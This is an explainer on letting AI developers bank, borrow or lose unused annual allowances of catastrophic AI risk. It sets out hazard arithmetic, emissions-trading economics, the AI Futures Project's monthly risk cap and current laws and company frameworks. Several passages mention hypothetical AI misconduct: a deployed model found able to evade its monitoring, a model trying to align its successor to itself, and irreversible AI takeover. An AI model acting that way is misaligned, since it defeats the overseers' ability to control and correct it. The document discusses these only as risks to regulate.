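# Banking and borrowing unused annual allowances of catastrophic AI risk

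## Annual AI risk allowances, and what banking and borrowing do to them

An annual AI risk allowance is a numerical limit on the catastrophic risk that one AI developer may create in a year. Catastrophe here usually means an irreversible loss of human control over AI systems, though some definitions also include mass deaths from weapons or cyberattacks that AI made possible. A regulator would set the limit, an independent assessor would estimate the risk from the developer's models and research, and the developer would have to keep that estimate under the limit.

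If the annual limit falls fast enough from year to year, the limits for all years add up to a finite total, which is the most risk a developer may ever create. But a developer will often stay below its limit, and someone has to decide what happens to the unused part. Under *banking*, the developer may use it in a later year. The alternative is *lapse*, in which the regulator cancels it at the end of the year. Under *borrowing*, the developer uses part of a later year's allowance now and has that much less when the later year comes. Banking and borrowing both come from emissions trading, where firms hold permits to pollute.

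A regulator could let developers bank and borrow allowances freely, forbid both, or allow limited banking with little or no borrowing. The choice affects both how much risk a developer creates over its lifetime and how much it can create in its worst year. No regulator is known to run such a system for AI.

### Hazard and how it adds up

The natural unit for such an account is hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe may occur given that none has occurred yet. The rate is conditional because a catastrophe of this kind can happen only once, so it can happen in year five only if it did not happen in years one to four.

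To get from hazard to probability, divide a year into many short intervals. If the hazard rate is λ and an interval has length dt, the chance of catastrophe in that interval is about λ dt, and the chance of getting through it is about 1 − λ dt. The chance of getting through the whole year is the product of all those terms. As the intervals shrink, the product approaches exp(−H), where H is the hazard added up over the year. The same holds over many years, with H as the sum of the yearly hazards, so the probability of a catastrophe at some point is

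P = 1 − exp(−H).

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives an example in which a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year makes H = 0.12. The probability of catastrophe within the year is then about 11%, slightly less than the 12% obtained by adding the monthly hazards.

Probabilities of catastrophe in different years can't simply be added. Two years that each carry a 50% chance of catastrophe carry a 75% chance together, because the second year's risk matters only in the half of cases where the first year passes without catastrophe. Hazards can be added. Each of those years has a hazard of ln 2, or 0.693, and the total of 1.386 converts to a probability of 1 − e^(−1.386), or 75%. Allowances that can be moved between years must therefore be measured in hazard, so that moving a unit from one year to another leaves the lifetime probability unchanged. The two measures are nearly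 equal for small amounts. A hazard of 2%, for example, corresponds to a probability of 1.98%.

A series of annual ceilings has a finite total only if the ceilings shrink quickly enough. A constant ceiling of 1% a year has no finite total. A developer that used all of it every year would reach a 39% probability of catastrophe after 50 years and 63% after 100, and the probability would keep rising towards 100%. The total can be infinite even if each ceiling is lower than the last. Ceilings of 1%, one half of 1%, one third of 1% and so on also have no finite total, though their sum grows very slowly and is only about 5.2% after a century.

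Annual ceilings that fall by a fixed proportion every year have a finite total, called the *cumulative budget*. If the first ceiling is c and each later one is r times the one before, with r below 1, the total is c/(1 − r). With a first ceiling of 1%, cutting by a tenth each year gives a total of 10%, and cutting by half each year gives 2%.

### State hazard and step hazard

Gan, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, distinguishes two kinds of hazard that a developer creates, and the distinction matters for what the developer can save. *State hazard* is the danger of operating a model of a given capability. It grows with time, because each further month of use gives the model another chance to act against its developer's intentions. *Step hazard* is the danger of moving to a more capable model whose properties nobody yet knows. In this definition, it depends on how much capability increases,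 not on how fast.

If an AI model carries a state hazard of h per month, and each unit of added capability carries a step hazard of k, then a year in which capability rises by ΔF has a hazard of roughly 12h + kΔF. Safety research can lower both terms, and Gan's model of a developer under a risk cap assumes that it lowers them in equal proportion.

A developer that pauses training removes the step hazard for as long as the pause lasts, but the state hazard continues until it also withdraws its existing models. A developer that makes the same advances more slowly incurs the same step hazard and more state hazard, unless it uses the extra time to make its models safer. The surplus that a cautious developer saves in a quiet year therefore comes mostly from steps it did not take.

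### A schedule of halving ceilings

Suppose the annual ceiling is 1% in year 1, 0.5% in year 2, 0.25% in year 3, and halves every year after that. The cumulative budget is 2%, so a developer that used every unit would have at most a 1.98% chance of causing a catastrophe. These figures are illustrative, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

Now suppose that a developer uses exactly half its allowance every year. With free banking, its account runs as follows.

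| Year | Annual ceiling | Hazard incurred | Bank balance at year's end | Most it could have incurred that year | As a multiple of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1% | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.75% | 1% | 2 |
| 3 | 0.25% | 0.125% | 0.875% | 1% | 4 |
| 4 | 0.125% | 0.0625% | 0.9375% | 1% | 8 |
| 5 | 0.0625% | 0.03125% | 0.96875% | 1% | 16 |

After year 3 the developer has a bank balance of 0.875%. The regulator issues another 0.125% for year 4, so the developer may incur 1.0% in that year, eight times the year's ceiling. In general, the balance after n years is 1 − 2⁻ⁿ percent and the next year's ceiling is 2⁻ⁿ percent, so the balance is 2ⁿ − 1 times that ceiling. By the start of year 10 the ceiling is below 0.002%, and the developer may incur 512 times the ceiling.

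The fifth column stays at 1% even though the scheduled ceiling halves every year. This developer, which has been careful throughout, can therefore incur a 1% risk in any year without breaking a rule, although the regulator thought that level tolerable only in year 1. If it uses all of its available allowance in year 4, its lifetime hazard to that point is 1.875%, the sum of the first four ceilings. Banking leaves that total unchanged but lets the developer exceed the ceiling in a particular year.

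Free borrowing would similarly let a developer incur the full 2% in year 1 and nothing afterwards, and the lifetime probability would still be 1.98%. But state hazard makes this hard to do, because the developer would have to take every hazardous model out of operation at the end of the first year and never run one again.

If unused allowances lapse each year, a developer that uses half its allowance every year ends with a lifetime total of 1%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to just under 1%. Lapse prevents the developer from using the other half later, but it doesn't lower the annual allowance, so a developer that used all of it every year would still reach 2%.

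The sums the regulator checks define the rules. Let cₜ be the ceiling in year t and uₜ the hazard the developer incurs that year.

- Under lapse, uₜ may not exceed cₜ in any year.
- Under free banking without borrowing, the running total u₁ + … + uₜ may not exceed the running total c₁ + … + cₜ, at any date.
- Under free banking and free borrowing, only the lifetime totals count: the sum of all the u's may not exceed the sum of all the c's.

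Each rule permits everything the one above it permits, and more.

A developer can use its banked allowance gradually over several years. Suppose a developer trains nothing new and keeps one model in service, with a steady-state hazard of 0.2% a year. That hazard is within the first three annual ceilings but exceeds the fourth. If unused allowances lapse, the developer must make the model safer or withdraw it at the start of year 4. If they can be banked, it can run the model unchanged for almost ten years, using a little of its banked allowance each year from the fourth on. Banking therefore permits both a sudden eightfold burst of risk and a small excess spread over several years, and much of the argument over banking depends on which of these one expects.

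### The AI Futures Project's monthly cap

The closest thing to a real proposal appears in *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 document from the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and policy scenarios for advanced AI. It offers four ways for the US government to slow frontier development. One is a temporary pause. Another would require companies to spend minimum shares of their computing power on outside customers and on published safety research. A third would limit the models that companies use to automate their own research, for instance to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. The last is a maximum risk threshold. The group calls this its best guess at the ideal regime, but concedes that the threshold needs more preparation and may be hard to run competently.

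Under the threshold, the government would name third-party assessors and give each of them employee-level access to frontier companies. Each assessor would estimate the risk that a given company will create over a specific future period. The estimates have to look forward because a regulator cannot learn from an irreversible failure after the fact. The regulator would then take a weighted average of the estimates, with the same weights for every company, and compare it with the cap. The group's example cap is 1% existential risk per company per month, meaning the risk of human extinction or the permanent disempowerment of humanity.

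The group derives the 1% from a chain of illustrative judgments. Its imagined assessors estimate that development at full speed would take 1.5 years to go from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. They put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover on that path at 75%. The risk regime might lower that chance to about 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. With three frontier companies, that averages roughly 1% per company per month.

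The hazard formula gives the same figure. A 40% probability is a cumulative hazard of 0.51, which, shared equally among three companies over 18 months, is 0.95% a month each. The group thinks domestic regulation could add at most a year or so of delay. A year's delay would extend the period to 30 months, and the same total would then allow each company only 0.57% a month.

These numbers are very large compared with the halving schedule. One company that used 1% every month would incur 12% hazard in a year, six times the lifetime budget in the worked example, and three such companies would bring the probability of catastrophe within the year to about 30%. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risk Tiers* that discussion tends to focus on individual companies' procedures, although society accepts the combined risk from all of them. A per-company cap therefore has to be judged by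 the total risk it allows across companies. The AI Futures Project itself calls its threshold enormously high in one sense, comparing it with the US aviation regulator's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for a catastrophic failure.

The group observes in its proposal that the early stages of the takeoff might carry less risk than the later ones, so the maximum for any month would be above the 1% average. This higher maximum allows for uneven risk over time, but the proposal includes no account for banking unused risk and no way to carry it forward.

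That solution has a drawback. Suppose that each company has 18 months and an intended total of 18% hazard, and that it incurs 0.4% a month for the first twelve. It then has 13.2% left for the last six months, or 2.2% a month. A regulator who wants to permit this could set the monthly maximum at 2.2% throughout. But a company that ran at the maximum from the first month would then incur 39.6%, and three such companies would raise the probability of catastrophe from 42% to about 70%. An account that issued 1% a month and let companies bank the surplus would permit the same late rise and still hold each company to 18%. But it would also let a company use its whole balance at once, which in the thirteenth month would mean 8.2%. A schedule of rising monthly caps could avoid both problems, but the regulator would need a good forecast of when the danger will come.

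If risk rises as AI becomes more capable, as this proposal supposes, an annual limit that falls every year will be tightest when developers find it hardest to meet, which would give them a strong reason to bank allowances beforehand. The AI Futures Project would also let the regulator adjust the target, tightening it if China adopted similar rules and relaxing it if China sped up, so developers who banked allowances could not be sure what the later limits would be.

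The same group's longer scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, includes a tradable cap on computing power rather than on risk. According to Rodriguez and Cox's notes on a podcast episode, countries in the scenario use this cap to hold economic growth to one doubling a year.

### Numerical ceilings in law and company policy

As far as published texts and reviews show, no AI law, code of practice or company framework in force in December 2026 sets a numerical limit on the catastrophic risk a developer may create in a year. None tracks unused risk either. The numbers that do appear in these documents measure other things.

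California and New York have gone furthest among American states in legislating on catastrophic AI risk. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require companies to mitigate catastrophic risks, which both define as risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than a billion dollars in damage. These definitions specify which events count, but they don't limit how probable such an event may be, in a year or over any other period. SB 53 also requires large developers to write and publish their own safety frameworks. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the law provides for fines of up to $1 million when a company violates the framework it wrote.

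The European Union's arrangement comes closer to a threshold on risk. Providers of the most capable models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Code says a provider must compare its risk estimates with tiers it defined in advance, and should release a model only when every systemic risk is at an acceptable level. Defining the tiers in advance stops a provider from raising its risk tolerance just before a release. But the provider decides what is acceptable, the tiers measure what a model can do, and none of these rules sets an annual amount of risk.

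Company frameworks also rely mostly on capability thresholds, which describe what a model would have to be able to do before the company must strengthen its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve such frameworks against 65 criteria and found none that expressed the company's risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. xAI came closest on severity for misuse, with a figure of more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses, but did not say what probability of such harm it would accept. Its numerical threshold for AI that improves itself measured the speed of progress, and was set at a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

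That review covered Anthropic's policy as of May 2025, and Anthropic has since rewritten it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy defined the safeguards that would keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, and Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put them in place in time. The version in effect since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates what the company will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry because, Anthropic argues, overall risk depends on several developers. Under the industry recommendations, a developer should give a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely, but the policy does not quantify "significantly". Anthropic (2026) says that its new Risk Reports quantify risk across all its deployed models. A risk account needs both a published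 estimate and a limit to compare it with, and the policy sets no limit.

Researchers have asked for such limits for some time. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that thresholds stating how much risk is too much are more principled than thresholds on capability. Its example is a rule that AI must not raise the likelihood of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Researchers have not agreed on the numbers. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), which questioned 166 experts in autumn 2024, found no consensus on how to justify a particular threshold.

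The phrase "risk budget" occurs in this literature with a different meaning. Caputo and colleagues mention that managers in safety-critical industries use risk budgets to balance safety against cost. In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) propose a risk budget for a single deployed AI system and divide it among the system's data, hardware and models. Their test compares the sum of the three risks with the sum of the three limits, so hardware risk below its limit can offset model risk above its limit. This moves allowance between parts of a system at one moment, whereas banking would move it between years.

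## The case for free banking and borrowing

If the cap is meant to limit the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, only the cumulative budget matters. The regulator can fix that total and let each developer move allowance freely between years, since the developer knows more than the regulator about what it costs to reduce risk in any given year.

### Why the order of the years doesn't matter

If a developer incurs hazards u₁, u₂, …, uₙ in years 1 to n, its chance of getting through all of them without a catastrophe is the product of the chances for each year:

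exp(−u₁) × exp(−u₂) × … × exp(−uₙ) = exp(−(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)) = exp(−H).

A product doesn't depend on the order of its factors, so a developer that incurs 1%, then 0.5%, then 0.25% has the same 1.73% chance of causing a catastrophe in those three years as one that incurs 0.25%, then 0.5%, then 1%. The order affects only when the catastrophe is likely to happen. The chance of one in year 1 is just under 1% for the first developer and 0.25% for the second.

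The same holds when a developer moves part of a year's hazard. An extra unit of hazard in any year raises the lifetime probability at the rate exp(−H), so an extra 0.1% in year 9 raises it by as much as an extra 0.1% in year 1. This assumes that the assessor measures hazard equally well in both years, and that incurring it in one year doesn't make other years more dangerous.

Williams (2002), in *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, models pollution permits when firms know their own costs and the regulator doesn't. In this model, if cuts in different years are perfect substitutes, meaning that one can always replace the other at a constant rate, a tradable total is always more efficient than a separate fixed limit for each year. Williams concludes that regulators should generally not allow banking for a flow pollutant, which does harm only in the period when a firm emits it. Banking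 usually helps with a stock pollutant, such as carbon dioxide, because the pollutant accumulates, which makes a cut this year a close substitute for a cut next year.

If only the lifetime probability matters, catastrophic hazard fits the case of a stock pollutant better than carbon dioxide does. Carbon dioxide slowly leaves the atmosphere and does some harm along the way, so the date of emission matters, whereas accumulated hazard never decays. But if a high risk in any single year is bad in itself, hazard is partly a flow pollutant, and Williams's argument then points towards fixed annual limits.

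### Why moving allowance lowers the cost

Reducing risk takes money and time. A developer may have to delay a release, restrict what a model can do, or move researchers from new products to safety work. The burden of these measures varies from year to year. For example, a delay hurts a developer's business more when a competitor has just released a stronger model than when no competitor is close.

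The halving schedule sets ceilings of 1% and 0.5% in its first two years. Suppose a developer would incur a hazard of 1.5% in each year if it made no effort to reduce it, and that cutting hazard by x percentage points costs $100 million times x² in year 1 and $200 million times x² in year 2. These numbers are invented, but each further cut would realistically cost more than the last, since a developer will normally make the cheapest cuts first.

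| Rule | Hazard in year 1 | Hazard in year 2 | Total hazard | Cost in year 1 | Cost in year 2 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ceilings | 1% | 0.5% | 1.5% | $25 million | $200 million | $225 million |
| Free banking | 0.5% | 1% | 1.5% | $100 million | $50 million | $150 million |

Under fixed ceilings, the last bit of hazard that the developer cuts costs $100 million per percentage point in year 1 and $400 million in year 2. The developer can therefore save money by cutting more in year 1 and less in year 2, until the last bit costs $200 million per percentage point in both years. By then it has banked 0.5%. The total hazard is the same, and the cost has fallen by a third.

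Borrowing works the same way when the expensive year comes first. If the multipliers were $400 million in year 1 and $100 million in year 2, the developer would borrow 0.2% from year 2 and pay $180 million in total instead of $200 million.

The regulator doesn't need to know any of these costs. A developer that can choose any schedule with the same total can still pick the regulator's schedule, so the extra freedom never raises its costs.

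### Interest and the price of allowances

That example left out interest. A developer that can put off a $100 million expense for a year keeps the money for that year, so it compares costs after discounting them to the present. If it discounts at a rate r and minimises the discounted cost of staying within a fixed total, the cost of the last unit of hazard it cuts in year t must equal

λ(1 + r)ᵗ,

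where λ is a constant that depends on how tight the budget is. That marginal cost therefore rises at the rate of interest. At 5% a year, it would be about 63% higher after ten years.

If developers could also sell allowances to one another, the market price would follow the same path. Suppose everyone expected the price to rise by 10% a year while interest was 5%. Developers would buy allowances now and bank them, which would push up today's price until the expected rise fell to 5%. If everyone expected a rise of only 2%, developers would sell their allowances, borrow more to sell, and invest the money, and today's price would fall.

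Rubin's (1996) *A Model of Intertemporal Emission Trading, Banking, and Borrowing* established this result for pollution permits. According to Hasegawa and Salant's (2015) survey, *The Dynamics of Pollution Permits*, firms in the model know all future costs and may emit more than their permits cover if they make up the shortfall by the end. Permit prices then rise at the rate of interest, and the market meets the cumulative target at the lowest discounted cost. Economists call this price path Hotelling's rule, after a theory about mines and oil wells, because the owner of a fixed stock of permits, like the owner of a fixed stock of oil, has to decide when to use each unit.

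Cronshaw and Brown-Kruse (1996), in *Regulated Firms in Pollution Permit Markets with Banking*, studied a market in which firms could bank permits but not borrow them. They found that firms will bank if permit prices rise at the rate of interest, and won't if prices rise more slowly. Without borrowing, prices can keep rising more slowly than the rate of interest, because firms that want to use next year's permits today can't. They still concluded that the market meets its targets at the lowest total cost, unless a regulator also controls the firms' profits, as many American states did with electricity companies.

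Hasegawa and Salant object that this conclusion depends on what one compares the market with, because the ideal planner in that model also has to stay within the permits issued so far. If the regulator issued every permit in the final year, firms couldn't bank anything, and a planner who could ignore the issue dates could reach the same total more cheaply. Borrowing is therefore worth most when the regulator issues allowances late. The economic case for it is weaker under a falling schedule, where allowances arrive early. In the halving example, half of the lifetime budget arrives in year 1, so a developer would usually want to bank.

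### What banking is worth when costs are uncertain

Unlike the firms in those models, AI developers don't know the future. An assessor may discover in March that an AI model already in use can evade its monitoring, which would make limiting risk that year much harder than the developer had expected.

Fell, MacKenzie and Pizer (2012), in *Prices versus Quantities versus Bankable Quantities*, modelled firms that face unpredictable cost shocks and can bank without limit but borrow little or nothing. In the simplest version of their model, a shock that would raise the permit price by $10 under fixed annual limits raises it by $10/(1 + s) with banking, where s is the number of further periods over which firms can spread the shock before they reach the borrowing limit. With nine such periods, the price rises by only $1. With none, it rises by the full $10.

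They then fitted the model to a proposed American cap on greenhouse gases and ran 10,000 simulations. Banking was worth about $1 billion a year more than fixed annual limits over the first twenty years. That was more than 80% of the gain from a carbon tax, which was close to the best possible policy under their assumptions. After twenty years banking added little, because firms had run down their banked allowances and expected to hit the borrowing limit.

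The size of the gain depended heavily on the schedule for issuing permits. In the main simulation, the regulator issued 6 billion tons of permits in the first year and reduced the amount by 3.4% a year, which gave firms a reason to save from the start. When Fell and colleagues issued the same total in equal annual amounts, firms wanted to borrow but couldn't, and they gained little from being allowed to bank. When firms could borrow up to four times the annual allocation, the system performed almost as well as the tax. This is the best evidence in these models for permitting borrowing as well as banking.

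A halving schedule would give AI developers an even stronger reason to save early than the 3.4% decline gave the simulated firms. Whether their savings would protect them as well as the firms' did depends on how long their problems last. Savings help most with temporary problems, such as a flaw that takes six months to fix. If a developer learns that its main safety method will never work on more capable models, its costs rise in every later year, and it has no cheaper year to move them to. Fell and colleagues likewise found that, with permanent shocks and no discounting, firms in their model had no reason to spread the cost. But in their main simulation, where 80% of each shock carried over into the next year, banking still delivered most of the possible gain for two decades.

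More recent work on the European Union's carbon market also finds that banking steadies firms' costs. Dubois, Sahuc and Vermandel (2025), in *A General Equilibrium Approach to Carbon Permit Banking*, estimated a model of the European economy in which firms could bank permits but not borrow them. When they fed the same shocks into a version without banking, most of its economic variables fluctuated too much.

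Firms may also be unsure about future rules, as they would be under the AI Futures Project's adjustable cap, and those that expect a tighter cap can prepare by saving allowances. Pizer and Prest (2020) show that permits that firms can move between years can produce the best possible outcome if firms predict such changes correctly and the government acts in the public interest. Under more realistic assumptions about government, they find that the advantage shifts back towards a tax. Weitzman (2020) is even more sceptical of such permits in *Prices or Quantities Can Dominate Banking and Borrowing*.

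### Use it or lose it

Letting unused allowances lapse also gives developers a bad incentive. Suppose in November of year 1 a developer has incurred 0.5% of hazard, half its annual ceiling. It has a new model nearly ready, but its safety team wants three more months of testing. Releasing the model now would add 0.4% to the year's hazard.

If unused allowance lapses, the remaining 0.5% will be worthless on 1 January. The developer gives up nothing under the cap by releasing early, and it may gain customers. It also knows that next year's ceiling will be only 0.5%, so any risky step will be easier to fit in this year. With banking, releasing early uses up allowance that the developer could have saved. The 0.5% left over from year 1 equals the ceilings for year 3 and all later years combined, so a developer that expects to struggle under those ceilings will want to keep it.

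In the halving example, letting unused allowance lapse limits a developer that uses half its allowance every year to half the lifetime hazard that banking would permit, but only if the developer is equally careful under both rules. If the rule leads it to use everything before each deadline, its lifetime hazard still reaches 2%, and sooner. By the end of year 3 it will have incurred 1.75%, compared with 0.875% for a developer that banks half of every year's allowance.

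Even so, letting unused allowances lapse gives a lower lifetime total risk unless developers use every allowance in full. If they use 80% of every ceiling, the total is 1.6%, below the 2% that developers who bank may eventually reach. The incentive argument is therefore strongest for early risk, because banking gives developers a reason to be safer than the law requires in the first years, though they may later use the allowance they saved.

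In pollution markets, firms that can bank allowances often emit less than the cap allows in a programme's early years, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's explainer *How Do Emissions Trading Programs Work?* The International Carbon Action Partnership's *Banking* (2023) adds a political benefit, which is that firms with large savings want strict future targets because these make their savings more valuable. This benefit would carry over to AI only in part. A developer that could sell its savings might well lobby for tighter ceilings, but one that could use them only for its own models would also have to comply with those ceilings.

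The incentive works only if developers trust the regulator to honour the allowances they save. Power Magazine quotes a warning that changes to the rules can raise emissions, because firms "use up or dump their banked allowances". Resources for the Future's *The Mixed History of EPA Management of Banked Emissions Allowances* describes how new policies and court decisions repeatedly limited the use of allowances that American power companies had saved, and concludes that such decisions can badly disrupt the market. An AI developer that expected the regulator to cancel its savings would behave much as it would if unused allowances lapsed.

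### A banking rule for AI computing power

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes letting AI companies bank allowances, but for computing power rather than catastrophic risk. Bornstein and Bedi want to make AI more energy-efficient and help smaller companies compete. They would cap the electrical power that companies use for inference (running finished models for customers), but not for training, because they think that would harm research.

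Each company would get free allowances based on the amount of computation it performs multiplied by a benchmark for the power each operation should need. An efficient company would have some left over, which it could sell or bank for future years.

Bornstein and Bedi then prove that companies use less computation under this system. Every operation a company performs uses up allowance it could have sold, so the price of allowances adds to the cost of computing. If that price equals the ordinary cost of an operation, and the benefit of extra computation declines at one plausible rate, their formula implies a cut of about 29%. The same reasoning explains why a bankable risk allowance would make developers more careful. But the proof covers a single year and leaves out banking, so it can't show how companies would use their saved allowances.

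A regulator also couldn't use their allowances as a stand-in for hazard, because a small, efficient model with dangerous abilities might need far less power than a harmless older one. The proposal also exempts training, the stage at which a developer creates a more capable model.

### Does it matter when the catastrophe comes?

People alive today have a reason to care which years carry the most risk, even if the total is fixed. A catastrophe in thirty years would leave them thirty more years of life than one tomorrow.

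This is a fair objection to the claim that only the total counts, but it counts in favour of banking. Let H(t) be the hazard that a developer has accumulated by date t. The chance that no catastrophe has happened by then is exp(−H(t)), and the expected number of years without one, over the next T years, is the sum of these chances over time:

∫₀ᵀ exp(−H(t)) dt.

At the end of any year, a developer that banks without borrowing has accumulated no more hazard than one that uses its full ceiling every year, so its chance of having avoided a catastrophe is at least as high. Borrowing has the opposite effect, because the developer incurs hazard earlier than the schedule would have allowed. Anyone who would rather have a catastrophe later than sooner should therefore prefer banking to using the full ceiling each year, and prefer using the full ceiling to borrowing, whatever their discount rate.

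The table shows the difference for someone with 50 years left to live, assuming a catastrophe would kill everyone and the developer eventually uses the whole 2% budget.

| When the developer incurs the hazard | Lifetime probability | Expected loss of life per person |
|---|---|---|
| All in year 1, by borrowing | 1.98% | about 358 days |
| On the halving schedule | 1.98% | about 351 days |
| Almost all in year 10, by banking | 1.98% | about 293 days |

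Each person loses only about a week from borrowing here, because the halving schedule already puts most of the hazard in the first two years. Banking until year 10 gains about two months. If the schedule fell more slowly, borrowing could do more harm, because developers could bring hazard forward from much later years.

However, a developer that discounts future costs would prefer, other things being equal, to pay for safety later and so take more of its risk now. Lappi, in *Emissions trading, non-compliance and bankable permits*, notes that emissions in Rubin's model start high and fall over time for this reason. A regulator could correct for this with a trading ratio other than one to one, and Hasegawa and Salant describe a version from Kling and Rubin that rewards banking and penalises borrowing. For catastrophic risk, though, the reward would increase the lifetime budget, for example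 by letting a developer save 0.2% and later use 0.25%. The penalty would reduce the budget, because a developer would have to repay, say, 0.25% for every 0.2% it borrowed.

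## The case for letting unused allowance lapse

Supporters of free banking start from the cumulative budget, while opponents start from the annual ceiling, which they see as the most risk a developer may impose on the public in one year. Nearly everyone who would die in a catastrophe had no say in the developer's plans. If 0.125% is the most they should have to bear in year 4, imposing less in year 1 doesn't give the developer a right to exceed it, just as driving 20 miles an hour below the speed limit all morning doesn't give a driver the right to exceed it by 20 in the afternoon.

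According to Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, many philosophers accept that people have a right against being put at risk of harm as well as a right against harm itself, though attempts to define the right against risk face well-known puzzles. An absolute right would rule out driving a car, so a workable version must permit people to impose some level of risk on one another. The annual ceiling would set that level.

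Barry and Cullity (2021) ask whether someone who imposes an excessive risk can make up for it by reducing risk by the same amount, as people try to do when they offset their greenhouse gas emissions. Berkey (2024), in *When Is It Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, reports that Barry and Cullity often accept offsetting by "sequestering", such as removing carbon dioxide from the air, but typically not by "forestalling", such as paying to prevent someone else's emissions. Berkey doubts that the distinction matters this much.

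A developer that creates 0.5% of risk in year 1 and banks the other half of its 1% allowance has added less risk than the law allowed, but it hasn't removed any. The comparison with offsetting isn't exact, because the regulator had already permitted the full 1%.

A developer may leave allowance unused for reasons other than restraint, such as late chips or a failed training run. The AI Futures Project describes a company that catches its model trying to align the next model to itself, and argues that a risk cap would push the company to withdraw the model until it had good safeguards. Under banking, every month the model spent out of service would add to the company's balance, so a company that had discovered its models were dangerous would gain the right to create more hazard later.

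### Turning unused allowance into safety

In the halving example, a developer that uses half its allowance every year creates 1% of hazard over its lifetime if the rest lapses, and up to 2% if it can bank it. Letting the unused half lapse makes the reduction in risk permanent.

Gan's simulations suggest that the unused share could be much larger than half. In the main scenario, a lab has at most 30 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that beats top human experts, under a ceiling of 4.92% hazard a month. If the lab stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, its total hazard would be 1.476 and the probability of catastrophe would be 77.2%. But a lab that does only what the ceiling requires accumulates far less hazard. The danger is greatest at the end, when the models are most capable, so the lab has to build up a lot of safety knowledge beforehand to bring the last model under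 the ceiling. That knowledge makes the earlier models safer too.

In the cheapest schedule of the kind Gan studies, the lab does only safety research for the first 7.5 months. It then follows the path it would have taken without regulation, but devotes more of its computing power to safety. This leaves an 8% probability of catastrophe, or a total hazard of about 0.083. The ceilings over the schedule's 25.5 months add up to about 1.25, so the lab uses less than 7% of its allowance.

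If the lab could bank its unused allowance, it would finish with a balance of about 1.17. An unregulated takeoff at full speed has a hazard of 1.386 in the same scenario, so the balance would cover about 84% of one. More likely, the lab would use its savings before the end. It could bank allowance during a long early pause, then develop at close to full speed with far less safety research, using the banked allowance to cover the dangerous final months. The numbers rest on the AI Futures Project's illustrative judgments, but the mechanism only requires that risk rises towards the end.

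A supporter of banking can answer that the regulator should issue less allowance, but to choose the amount, the regulator would have to know in advance how well safety research works, and nobody has measured this. Gan notes that a cumulative budget would limit the probability of catastrophe directly, and a budget of 0.083 would hold the lab to 8% whether or not it could bank. A lab that spent a full year on safety research, and then put all its spare computing power into more of it, would reach 8% if the research were 69% as productive as Gan's central estimate, and 2% if it were as productive as estimated. A budget of 0.083 would suit the first case. In the second, the lab would have about 0.063 left over, which it could use later under banking but would lose under lapse.

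The lab might also respond to good news by doing less safety research. Gan's cheapest schedule assumes the central estimate and still ends at 8%, because the lab stops once it can meet the ceiling. Letting allowance lapse leaves the legal maximum unchanged and gives developers a reason to use allowance before it expires. The predicted safety gain therefore depends on how developers behave, although in this scenario even a lab that cares only about cost leaves most of its allowance unused.

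### Survived risk is past

By the start of year 4 in the halving example, three years have passed without a catastrophe, and the hazard the developer created in those years can no longer hurt anyone. The public still faces the hazard from later years, for which the ceilings add up to 0.125% + 0.0625% + … = 0.25%. If the regulator lets the developer use its banked allowance of 0.875%, the possible total rises to 1.125%, which is 4.5 times as much.

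Another developer might have used all its allowance in the first three years and also reached year 4 safely. Under banking, this careless developer may then create at most 0.25% more hazard, while the careful one may create 1.125%. But if the benefits in year 4 justify another 0.875% of hazard, the regulator has a reason to permit it to both developers; otherwise, it should permit it to neither. What they did in years 1 to 3 bears on the danger to people alive in year 4 only as evidence of how carefully each would use the allowance.

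Taken too far, this reasoning would also undo the cumulative budget. The careless developer could say that its own 1.75% is also in the past and ask for a fresh 1%. A regulator that agreed every year would permit 1% a year forever, with no limit on the total. Opponents of banking therefore need a reason for the ceilings to keep falling that doesn't depend on how much risk the developer has already taken. One possible reason is that developers should be getting better at making their models safe.

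Supporters of banking reply that a schedule is a promise. In year 1 the regulator told the developer that it could keep what it didn't use, and the developer delayed a release partly for that reason. If the regulator cancels the balance in year 4, it will have benefited from the delay without giving the developer the allowance it promised, and no developer will save allowance again.

This is a good argument against cancelling balances that developers have already built up. It is much weaker against lapse, because a regulator that announces in year 1 that unused allowance will expire has broken no promise. A promise of banking would also be hard to believe. By the past-risk argument, every year without a catastrophe gives the regulator a new reason to cancel the savings, and developers can foresee this. Hasegawa and Salant describe a related problem in a 1995 model by Biglaiser and colleagues,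 in which firms invest in equipment that reduces pollution. A regulator that can't bind itself will later want to depart from the permit plan that was best at the outset, though not from the best tax plan. The model has no banking, but saved allowance would tempt the regulator in the same way.

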